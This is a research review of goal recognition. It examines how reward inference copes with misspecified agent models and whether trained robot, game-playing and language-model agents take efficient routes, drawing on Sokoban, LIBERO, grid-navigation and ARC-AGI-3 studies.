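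Skalse and Abate prove that it isn't enough to exclude reward functions that are close to zero. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for every action, and an extra 0.01 for one of them, has a large reward function but only slightly prefers that action to the others. This is less of a concern if the agent has strong preferences over the options relevant to the recogniser. But if an agent almost always takes its best action, its behaviour reveals little about how it ranks the others.

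### When small errors in the model stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured error in the model of the agent by the KL divergence between the policy it predicts and the agent's real policy, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

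When agents choose from a continuous range of actions, the inferred objective can be very wrong even if the model of the agent is almost right. For any model and any set of observed actions, there is an agent whose policy is as close as you like to the model's, but for which the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. For example, suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether it prefers low or high numbers. The recogniser sees only one choice, 0.9, and infers a high θ. The agent may really have a θ close to 0 but also be attracted to numbers within a tiny distance of 0.9. If that interval is narrow enough, the agent will rarely pick a number in it, so its policy is almost the same as that of an ordinary agent with the same θ.

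Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived, because the agent's quirk has to coincide exactly with the recorded data. They then prove a positive result for models and agents that satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. If $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter and $\theta^*$ the true one, then on average over data sets

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

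where $D$ is the average KL divergence over the states the agent visits and $c$ is a positive constant that measures how sharply the behaviour depends on the parameter. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The condition roughly requires that once an action has become less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again as the parameter rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, so it isn't safe to take for granted.

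The paper also bounds $D$ for an agent whose discount factor differs from the assumed one. The bound is proportional to the difference between the two factors, so it shrinks as the difference does, but it can be very loose. For the agent that chooses between 1 now and 3 later, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and β = 1, the bound is 96, while the actual divergence is about 0.33.

Hong and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's finding that any error in the discount factor can be disastrous, but the two papers allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single set of parameters, which excludes the enormous offsetting rewards in the detour example. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. They also criticise the use of squared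 distance, because it can be large when every reward is doubled, even though the ranking of policies stays the same. It is also small when the signs of a set of tiny rewards are flipped, which reverses the whole ranking.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues support their optimism, but they used simple reward functions. In three small grids, the agent could go to a goal or stop at a closer waypoint with a reward of 1, and only the goal's reward was unknown. Some simulated agents underestimated the chance of slipping, and others discounted too steeply. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward rose with the error in the model of the agent, without sudden jumps. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, where the pad's position was unknown and the simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or hadn't finished learning the game.

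To test this with real behaviour, researchers trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and when the pad was off to one side, they often crashed before moving far enough across. A recogniser that assumed skilled play would tend to place the pad too close to the middle. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation policy into a near-optimal model, the estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. This is good evidence that partial corrections help when they bring the model closer to the player's actual behaviour. Someone who doesn't already have the true policy might correct the wrong thing, which the experiment doesn't test.

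### Irrational agents can be easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) separated the harm from irrationality from the harm from a wrong model. They simulated agents with various biases by changing one part of the calculation an optimal planner would make. Some overestimated their control over random events, some were too optimistic, some weighed losses more heavily than gains, and some planned only a few steps ahead. The tests included 20 randomly generated environments, in which the recogniser had to choose among 64 possible reward functions. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability the recogniser gave to the true reward function, so lower was better.

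Assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference far more than the biases themselves did. When the recogniser had the correct model of each agent, its scores varied fairly little from one bias to another. When it modelled biased agents as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour, because the score penalises confident mistakes. A recogniser that assigns equal probability to all 64 reward functions scores 4.2, while one that puts most of its probability on a wrong answer and only 1 in 1,000 on the truth gets a worse score of 6.9.

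Chan and colleagues illustrate both the harm and a surprising benefit with a short-sighted agent on a 5-by-5 grid of ice. The grid has holes that carry a penalty of 10 and two places where the agent can collect a reward. The larger reward is worth 4, and the safe route to it goes round a hole. A rational agent makes this detour whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and makes the detour if it is worth nothing. A recogniser that knows how far ahead this agent plans can therefore tell which value the smaller reward has, which it could not do by watching a rational agent.

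In another example, the agent plans at most four steps ahead, so it doesn't consider the more distant reward and heads for the closer one. A recogniser that doesn't know this and assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly conclude that the closer reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. This is the same mistake as undervaluing a reward of 3 because the agent wouldn't wait for it.

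The benefit also appeared in a simulation of a driver who could merge between two cars. There were four possible reward functions, so a recogniser that ignored the driver's behaviour would score 1.39. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged similarly under all four, and the recogniser scored 1.38, so it learned almost nothing. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the recogniser scored 0.69, the equivalent of narrowing four possibilities down to two. The short-sighted driver's behaviour was more informative because it left the road to overtake when its reward function put enough weight on speed.

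Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. An optimal agent always picks the larger reward, whether the choice is between 1 and 2 or between 1 and 5. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 picks the 2 about 73% of the time and the 5 about 98% of the time, so we can infer from its error rate how much more it values the larger reward. But more irrationality isn't always better, since an agent that acts completely at random reveals nothing about its reward. In the random environments, every bias except the one that distorts gains and losses made the agent's reward easier to infer than a rational agent's at some strength. This comparison favors the biases because it uses the best strength for each.

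Chan and colleagues found that the recogniser didn't need an exact model to do better than it did with the Boltzmann assumption. Modelling the right type of bias was often enough, even if its strength was wrong. The recogniser even did better when it modelled the wrong kind of short-sightedness, with an agent that stopped planning after a fixed number of steps modelled as one that discounted steeply, or the reverse. However, each simulated agent had only one bias, so the tests don't show how well a recogniser would do if it modelled one bias correctly in an agent that had several.

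## Do learned robot and game-playing policies take efficient routes?

Chan and colleagues knew their simulated agents' biases because they had chosen them, but nobody knows a trained policy's biases in advance. The policy may take indirect routes because training went wrong or because it succeeded at something other than finding the shortest route, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

### Why a trained policy may take an indirect route

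Rewards often include more than distance. Robot designers may add penalties for jerky movement, energy use or passing too close to an obstacle. If a policy takes a wide path around the corner of a table because the risk of a collision outweighs the extra distance, its route is optimal under its own reward, even though it looks wasteful to an observer who measures only distance.

Physical limits on movement have a similar effect. According to Tesch and colleagues, most goal recognisers for continuous spaces use a geometric path that avoids obstacles but ignores how the robot speeds up, slows down and turns. They instead use a fifth-degree polynomial, a smooth curve that matches the robot's position, velocity and acceleration at both ends. Suppose a robot is travelling east at 1 metre per second and has 10 seconds to come to rest at a point 10 metres due north. After a third of that time, their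 curve puts it 2.0 metres east and 2.1 metres north of its starting point. A recogniser based on straight-line paths would infer that it was heading northeast.

An agent may also go out of its way to gather information. A robot looking for a mug might check the desk on its way to the kitchen. Checking the desk is a detour to an observer who knows the mug is in the kitchen, but it may be the best move for a robot that doesn't know where the mug is.

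Many robots learn by behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to do what human demonstrators did in the same situation. This training doesn't take the efficiency of the route into account. If the demonstrators lifted the arm higher than necessary before each grasp, a perfectly trained policy will do the same. The extra movement is inefficient for the task, but it isn't a training error, and the policy has no measure of route efficiency of its own.

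Some reinforcement learning methods add a bonus for varied actions, partly to keep the agent exploring. The bonus can make longer routes more common than the shortest one. Suppose one route to the goal takes 4 steps and eight routes take 5, and the agent chooses each route with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{length}}$. Together, the longer routes are $8e^{-5}/e^{-4} \approx 2.9$ times as likely as the short one, so the agent takes a longer route about 75% of the time. The short route is still the most likely single route, at about 25%, compared with about 9% for each longer route.

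This mixture is optimal for an agent that maximises the entropy of its routes (a measure of their variety) minus their average length. The mixture scores −2.6 on this objective, while always taking the short route scores −4. A recogniser given the objective and accounting for every route would predict the probability of each route exactly. Given the whole route, Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 test, which accepts only optimal plans, would reject the true goal in three runs out of four.

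Finally, a policy can act badly in states it rarely encountered during training. Behaviour cloning is especially prone to this, because a small error can take the robot into a state that the demonstrations don't cover. The resulting detours are suboptimal under the agent's own cost function as well as the observer's. A recogniser with a better cost function could therefore explain the wide swing round the table, but not these detours.

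### A network that walks in circles before it acts

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a small neural network trained to play the game by reinforcement learning, using a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues published in 2019. The reward is −0.1 for each step, 1 for putting a box on a target, and 10 for finishing the level. Despite the penalty for each step, the network sometimes walks in a loop back to where it was without touching a box. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels.

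The loops are thought to give the network time to compute. It does a fixed amount of calculation at each step and carries the results to the next, so extra steps let it improve its plan before it makes a push it can't undo. The reward makes this worthwhile. A four-step loop lowers the total reward by 0.4, while solving a level instead of getting stuck adds at least 11, counting the bonus for finishing and the reward for the last box. Ignoring discounting, the loop increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of solving the level by about 4 percentage points.

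That shows loops could be useful, but they might still be accidents. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network extra computing time by showing it the opening position repeatedly without letting it move. Most loops normally begin within the first five steps of a level, and six steps of extra computing time eliminated about 75% of these early loops. In another test, they waited until the network was about to start a loop, then held it still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it would have taken after the loop, for at least 30 steps.

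The researchers also trained new versions of the network that could stand still, which the original couldn't. Standing still carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 per step, while the penalty for moving remained 0.1. The lower the penalty for standing still, the more the network did so, but the total number of steps it spent looping or standing still remained roughly constant. This is good evidence that most loops are a way of waiting. If they had been navigation errors, lowering the penalty for standing still shouldn't have reduced them.

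The researchers also trained a simple linear model to decode the network's planned box movements from its internal activations, and scored each plan by how well it matched what the network went on to do. At the start of a loop, the plan's F-score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes where the network wasn't looping. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 otherwise. The low starting score fits the explanation well. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a poor plan has more room to improve whether or not the agent is looping.

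Some loops do seem useless. About a quarter of the early ones remained when the network had free thinking time, and Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a small fraction may be accidental. After the network has made a level impossible to solve, it also walks in circles until time runs out.

In other levels, which the network solved with six thinking steps but not without them, its mistake was to act too directly. Without the thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could make the rest of the puzzle impossible. An observer who equated efficiency with competence would therefore have judged the failed attempt to be the better one.

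These loops would mislead a recogniser that treats wasted steps as a sign of irrationality. For example, Masters and Sardina's self-modulating formula would lower the recogniser's confidence after a loop and never fully restore it, even though the network's plan is usually better after the loop than before.

### Why the Sokoban network prefers short routes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design on levels that offered a short route and a long one, either for the agent to walk or for it to push a box along. The network normally took the short route. The researchers then altered its internal activations to mark the short route as one it would not use and to point it towards the long one. The altered network solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56%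 to 81% of the box levels, depending on the layer altered. Random changes of similar size succeeded 4% to 34% of the time. The network's efficiency therefore depends on an internal plan that researchers can read and edit. The evidence that it takes the short route by default is narrower, because the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined how the network from the 2024 study builds its plan. Parts of its internal state act as maps, one for each direction, that mark the squares where a box or the agent will move in that direction. Planned routes grow across these maps a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network usually chooses a shorter route because it connects first. The strength of the activations doesn't reflect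 the length of the route, although the training reward penalised every step. The researchers used these findings to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

A shortest-path model can therefore predict this network's choices without describing how it makes them, but only where the shortest route is also the first to connect. It generally is, but the network has other tendencies that could interfere. The connections that extend a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so the network tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. In one level, a box had two equally short routes, down then right or right then down, and an imbalance in the connections favoured going down first. A recogniser that compared only the routes' lengths could not have predicted this.

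The network also has limits that extra time can't overcome. The 2024 study replaced the network's output stage to let it play on larger grids, then tested it on long zigzag corridors. The network solved these on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on anything larger, however many thinking steps it had. The 2025 study got the network to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, which helped it hold longer routes in its plan. A delay caused by this kind of weakness wouldn't disappear when the agent had more time, so the free-time test can help distinguish it from useful waiting.

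### How robot arms waste time

Many recent robot arms run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Researchers usually report only how often these models succeed. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 earlier benchmarks and evaluation methods and found only two that also measured how the robot moved.

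They measured this themselves for three models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They ran each model under normal conditions and then changed one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the camera angle or the arm's starting position. The table below shows the results for ten tasks with a changed camera angle. The last three columns give the median change across tasks between the same model's successful runs under normal conditions and its successful runs with the changed angle. Jerk measures how abruptly the arm's acceleration changes.

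| Model | Success, normal camera | Success, changed camera | Duration | Distance travelled by the hand | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.8% | 69.7% | +22.5% | +6.1% | +24.1% |
| VLANeXt | 99.2% | 68.0% | +4.2% | −3.0% | +3.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.8% | 43.4% | +15.6% | −1.8% | +35.3% |

The arms mostly lost time without travelling much farther. With π0.5, the gripper also opened and closed 38% more, and in one run the robot dropped the bowl and had to pick it up again. This kind of fumbling would hardly change a recogniser's estimate of efficiency if it measured distance, but would make the agent appear much less efficient if it measured time. The success rate is a poor guide to which models fumble, since π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded about equally often.

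These figures may understate the hesitation because they leave out failed runs. Suppose a robot normally recovers from a missed grasp, but can't when the camera has moved. Runs with a missed grasp now count as failures, so the remaining successes look cleaner. Higham and colleagues suggest this as one reason successful runs became more alike under some conditions. For example, when they changed the lighting in another set of tasks, variation in gripper movement fell by 28% for π0.5 and 21% for VLANeXt.

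Small changes to a model can also make it less efficient with little or no effect on its success rate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inference Efficiency to Embodied Efficiency*, deleted some of the models' weights, a common way to make them smaller. In one LIBERO task, π0.5 succeeded every time with either 5% or 20% of its weights removed, but it took 13 seconds in the first case and 21 in the second. On a harder benchmark called Bridge, removing 5% of the weights of an earlier model, π0, lengthened the hand's path by 46.2% and lowered the success rate by only 0.2%. These effects were unusually large. Averaged over four sets of LIBERO tasks, removing weights lengthened the path by at most 5.6%.

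Li and colleagues also showed how much a movement's efficiency depends on how it is measured. When they added detailed instructions about minimising energy to π0.5's prompt, the robot's jerk fell by 13% to 26%, but it took 4% to 11% longer to finish. The distance its hand travelled didn't change.

### How much of the waste was avoidable?

Speeding up a robot can show whether its slowness served a purpose. *PathTime-VLA* (2026) tested a policy trained on demonstrations and human corrections at up to three times its normal speed. In an insertion task, the policy succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 attempts at every speed. At triple speed, its successes fell from 19 to 16 in a microwave-opening task and from 19 to 5 in a task with tape. The slow pace was therefore necessary for handling the tape but apparently not for the insertion, where the policy may have copied its demonstrators' pace. An observer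 could not have distinguished these two cases by the robot's speed alone.

A faster policy on the same robot is also evidence that the slower one took unnecessary steps. On three tasks with a real Agilex Piper arm, the model in *MotionVLA* (2026) reduced the average number of steps from 338 to 282 and raised the success rate from 28.7% to 41.9%. If the runs are comparable, the slower policy could have saved at least 16% of its steps.

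*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) gives a more direct demonstration, because the researchers didn't change the robot's policy. They trained a second model to choose the wording of the instructions while the robot worked, and the real robot then finished most tasks in fewer steps. The extra steps it had taken before were therefore not required by its body or its trained weights.

Indirect movement is easier to see when the agent has to steer a whole body. *HumanCLAW* (2026) gave general-purpose vision-language models control of a humanlike body. Gemini-2.5 had a competitive success rate but the jerkiest movement of the models tested. It swayed from side to side and reversed the direction of its turn on about one step in five. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes spun on the spot. All the models used the same system to generate walking, so the differences came from their decisions about where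 to go. Each reversal could change which goal a recogniser ranked first, as the zigzag did in Masters and Sardina's example.

All these comparisons use another learned policy, or the same policy under different conditions, as the baseline. They can therefore show that one robot is slower than another, but not how far either is from the best possible route. Knowing that a policy travels 6% farther than its baseline is of little use for goal recognition if the baseline already travels twice as far as it needs to.

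*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) measures path efficiency without comparing the policy to another one. It divides the straight-line distance between the start and end of the hand's path by the distance the hand travelled, so a straight path scores 1. But tasks often require the hand to go somewhere else first. If a hand moves 30 centimetres east to pick up a block and then 40 centimetres north to put it down, it travels 70 centimetres, ends up 50 centimetres from where it started, and scores only 0.71, although no shorter path would have completed the task. A fairer baseline would be a planner that had to visit the same places with the same arm, or a skilled person operating that arm. Without such a baseline, we can't say how close these robots come to the shortest path.

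### Where a shortest-path model is a fair approximation

The assumption of efficient routes best suits policies trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for each step and acting in a familiar, fully visible environment. The Sokoban network mostly fits this description, and it normally took the shorter route when it had a choice. But a recogniser should give little weight to the network's loops at the start of a level, and it can't use route length to predict which of two equally long routes the network will take. The assumption also becomes less reliable on grids much larger than those the network trained on.

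How often a policy trained with a bonus for varied actions takes an efficient route depends on the size of the bonus relative to the penalty for each step, and on how many slightly longer routes there are. In the example with one route of 4 steps and eight of 5, raising the penalty per step from 1 to 4 would cut the policy's use of longer routes from 75% of the time to 13%, so a shortest-path model would be right most of the time.

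It is less certain that robot arms that copy demonstrators take efficient routes. When the objects on a table are far apart, the hand's general direction is probably good evidence of which one it is reaching for, even if its path isn't the shortest. Pauses, slow movements and repeated grasps are much weaker evidence that the goal has changed, because they also occur in runs where the robot completes its original task. The demonstrations would probably be a better guide than a planner to how such a robot moves, at least in situations they cover.

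The shortest-path approximation is poor for general-purpose models that reverse direction every few steps. It may also get worse as tasks get harder, since *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that a language model chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. For robots with momentum or a reward for smooth movement, the shortest path is the wrong baseline even if the policy is perfect, and the error is largest where the robot has to turn sharply. A recogniser that had the robot's real costs and limits could correct much of this error by planning with them.

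## Do language-model agents act efficiently towards the goals they are given?

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in words, so anyone who has read the prompt can check each move against a known goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model received a square grid as text, including every wall, and chose one move at a time. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

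### A grid with every wall in view

The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide. Each size came in six wall densities, from open to a maze with no loops. The researchers generated ten grids for each of the 30 combinations and ran the agent ten times on each grid. They stopped a run once it had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. Their main measure was per-action accuracy, the share of moves that lay on a shortest route from the agent's current position.

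Accuracy fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in the mazes. Part of the drop in mazes comes from how accuracy is measured. If the goal lies diagonally across open ground, two of the four moves are optimal, so a random move is optimal 50% of the time. In a maze only one move is optimal, so the figure is 25%. But this effect is much too small to explain an error rate that rises from zero on open grids to 33% in mazes.

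The accuracy figures also understate the waste. If an agent on a 10-step route takes one step away from the goal, it needs another step to undo the mistake, and that second step counts as optimal. The agent then makes 11 optimal moves out of 12, an accuracy of 92%, but its route is 20% longer than necessary.

A Boltzmann recogniser would need a different β for different grid sizes. If two moves are right and two are wrong at every step, an accuracy of 97% corresponds to a β of about 1.8 and an accuracy of 79% to about 0.65. A recogniser calibrated on small grids would therefore be overconfident on large ones. On the larger grids, accuracy was also lower when the agent was farther from the goal. Its moves were therefore least reliable at the start of a long route, when a guess about its goal would be most useful.

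The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure across 300 pairs of grids. This is fairly good evidence that the agent doesn't navigate better in some directions than others. It doesn't rule out habits in choosing between equally short routes, because an agent that always went up before going sideways would score the same on a grid and its mirror image.

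### The useless key

In another test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

The 75% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Every step on a grid takes the agent closer to the key or farther from it, so about half of random errors would move it towards the key. The share would be higher if the key and the goal were in opposite directions, because steps away from the goal would then tend to approach the key. The 17% figure is better evidence that the key attracted the agent, since the agent made few mistakes overall.

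Suppose a recogniser has two candidate goals, "reach the square" and "get the key, then reach the square", and fetching the key always takes two extra steps. With β = 1 and equal priors, the second goal has a probability of 0.88 after a run that goes via the key. The recogniser would therefore infer the second goal in about one run in six and the first in the others. If it combined the runs and assumed that the goal was the same in all of them, it would infer the first goal, because an agent whose goal included the key would seldom leave it behind.

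Inverse reinforcement learning could instead assign a small reward to the key. The agent's accuracy in this test suggests a β of about 2. At that value, an agent with no reward for the key would make the two-step detour in about 2% of runs, and the key would have to be worth about 1.2 steps to raise that to 17%. Adding this reward describes the behaviour better than either goal on the list, but it may not predict what the agent would do with a different prompt.

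The researchers conjecture that the agent associates keys with progress because it learned about games in training. The prompt could also explain the detours. Even when there was no door, it described how keys and doors work and emphasized that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. If the agent was applying these instructions too broadly, removing them should eliminate the detours, whereas at least some should remain if the attraction comes from training.

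A third test gave the agent two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers call this a bias towards the key, but they don't report how often the agent took the same route when the key wasn't there, so it may already have preferred that side. The agent reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4% of the time against 75.5%), but with about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could easily be chance.

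### Did the agent misread the grid?

An agent that pursues its goal as well as it can may still make a wrong move if its picture of the grid is wrong. To test for this, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to identify what was in each square from the model's internal activations. The probe was correct about 70% of the time, and its best estimate of the goal's position was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. It was much less accurate at locating walls.

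The researchers treated the recovered map as the agent's beliefs and worked out the optimal moves on it. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on this map. They concluded that many of the agent's failures came from imprecise beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a move that is wrong on one map has a fair chance of being right on any map that puts the goal somewhere else. The recovered map also explained the agent's moves no better than the real grid did. On the largest grids, 60% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the recovered map, and 61% of the moves that were mistakes on the recovered map were optimal on the real grid. On the smallest grids, the figures were 48% and 87%. The recovered map did better when the researchers considered several possible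 positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions can only increase the number of moves that count as optimal.

Another probe was trained to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time before the agent had reasoned about it and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about a plan, but much less about its later steps.

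A model may not use the information that researchers can read from it. When the researchers replaced activations in one layer with activations from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere, the chosen move didn't change in any of 456 trials, but it always changed when they replaced the activations in every layer. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with a larger model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. They found 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, from whose output they could tell which coding subtask the model was about to start. Inserting that output while the model was writing in another programming language usually made it carry out the same subtask.

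Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task, compares it with the progress so far and works out what is left, rather than carrying its goal forward from step to step. If navigation works the same way, an agent could keep its goal and still retrace its steps because it failed to account for where it had already been.

### Backtracking and unchecked actions

GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps when the researchers hid parts of the grid and revealed squares only as they came into view within a radius of three. It also walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning was mostly about the next move and almost never mentioned earlier ones. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and returned to known dead ends, though the researchers didn't see it try to walk into walls.

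They don't report how often any of this happened, and they left hidden grids out of the main study. But the examples show that an agent that fits a shortest-path model on a small open grid can stop fitting it once it has to remember what it has seen. Unlike most of the Sokoban network's loops, this backtracking had no apparent benefit.

Most benchmarks for web and software agents check only whether an agent ended up in the right place, so they can't show how direct its route was. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) checked every action. It used 50 tasks written in ordinary language, including block-stacking, deliveries and assigning hospital beds, and kept a formal model of each task hidden from the agents. It tested four older models that weren't trained for long reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version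 of each.

When the models had to write a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. Of all the successful plans, 83% were as short as possible. The average ratio of the shortest length to the actual length was 0.95, which implies that the remaining plans were roughly 40% too long. The assumption that plans are near-optimal would therefore fit most of the successes.

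The successful plans are a selected group, though. Under most prompting methods, about half of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold, such as picking up a block that has another on top of it. The test counted every such plan as a failure, even if the agent could have recovered and reached the goal in more steps. An environment that allowed recovery would probably show more wasted steps among the successes.

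The agents did worse when they acted one step at a time, with a best success rate of 40%. They could have looked up the task, planned everything and then carried out the plan, so the environment didn't force this drop. They checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, even though they had been advised to check when unsure. Illegal actions stayed about as common when a second call to the same model reviewed each action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents commit to actions too confidently, based on beliefs they rarely check.

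No valid plan for any goal contains an illegal action, so a cost-based recogniser that had to account for an attempted one would rule out every candidate goal. Impossible tasks cause a similar problem. The models identified a task as unsolvable in only 9% of attempts, and otherwise usually tried to carry it out. A recogniser with a correct model of the task would give the real goal zero probability, since no plan achieves it. In both cases, the recogniser would need to plan with the agent's mistaken beliefs about what it can do.

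### How ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark by the ARC Prize Foundation that counts the actions an agent needs to complete unfamiliar games. Each game is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. For each level, the foundation ranks the human players who completed it by how few actions they took, and uses roughly the middle player as its baseline. If that player took $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for completing the level is

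$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right).$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that doesn't complete the level scores zero. The foundation stops the agent at five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game can't exceed 100%. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, applies the cap after squaring, as described above.

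The paper's April 2026 revision lists Claude Opus 4.6 with the best score at release, 0.50%. The model played 55 games that the foundation keeps private, without a harness (extra software to help it keep notes or plan). According to *Schema* (2026), the 25 public games have 183 levels, about seven each. If the private games are similar, a model could score 0.50% by completing only the first level, at human efficiency, in about eight of the 55 games. The score therefore mostly reflected failure to complete levels and is weak evidence of how directly the model would have acted once it understood a game.

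Scores rose quickly after that. The ARC Prize Foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The second figure is for the foundation's Standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. If each model completed every level and was equally efficient on all of them, Claude Opus 5 needed about 1.8 times as many actions as the human baseline, and GPT-6 Astra about 1.26 times as many. Each could instead have got the same score by completing fewer levels more efficiently. *VISTA* also reports total action counts, which help to separate runs with equal scores.

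On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The efficiency an observer sees therefore depends on both the model and its harness. A β estimated in one harness could be much too low or too high for the same model in another.

An agent can score near 100% without taking the shortest route. The human players also had to discover the rules, so the baseline includes their exploratory moves and mistakes. Someone who already knew the rules might have finished in far fewer actions. For goal recognition, a separate score for the moves an agent makes after working out the goal would be more useful, because a shortest-path model assumes that the agent knows the goal.

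Researchers also disagree about what causes the wasted actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is perception rather than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception isn't the limiting factor, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used a harness developed at Duke. This result shows that the model could perceive that game well enough to win. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness, which either poor perception or poor planning could explain.

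### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Lowering β allows for an agent's random mistakes but not for its habits, so a recogniser needs to know which kind of mistake language models make. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

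Bias is the error that remains when the model's answers are averaged across runs, and variance measures how much the answers differ from run to run. The study's main measure is variance divided by total error, which the paper calls error-incoherence. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same errors in every run, to 1, when all the error comes from variation between runs.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, AI safety questions, and SWE-bench, in which coding agents fix real software bugs. Errors were more inconsistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer and on bugs where they took more actions. Since harder tasks also tend to take longer, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same task. Errors were still more inconsistent in the longer attempts, although average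 scores were similar.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so their aim at the right point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent can't average actions that it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

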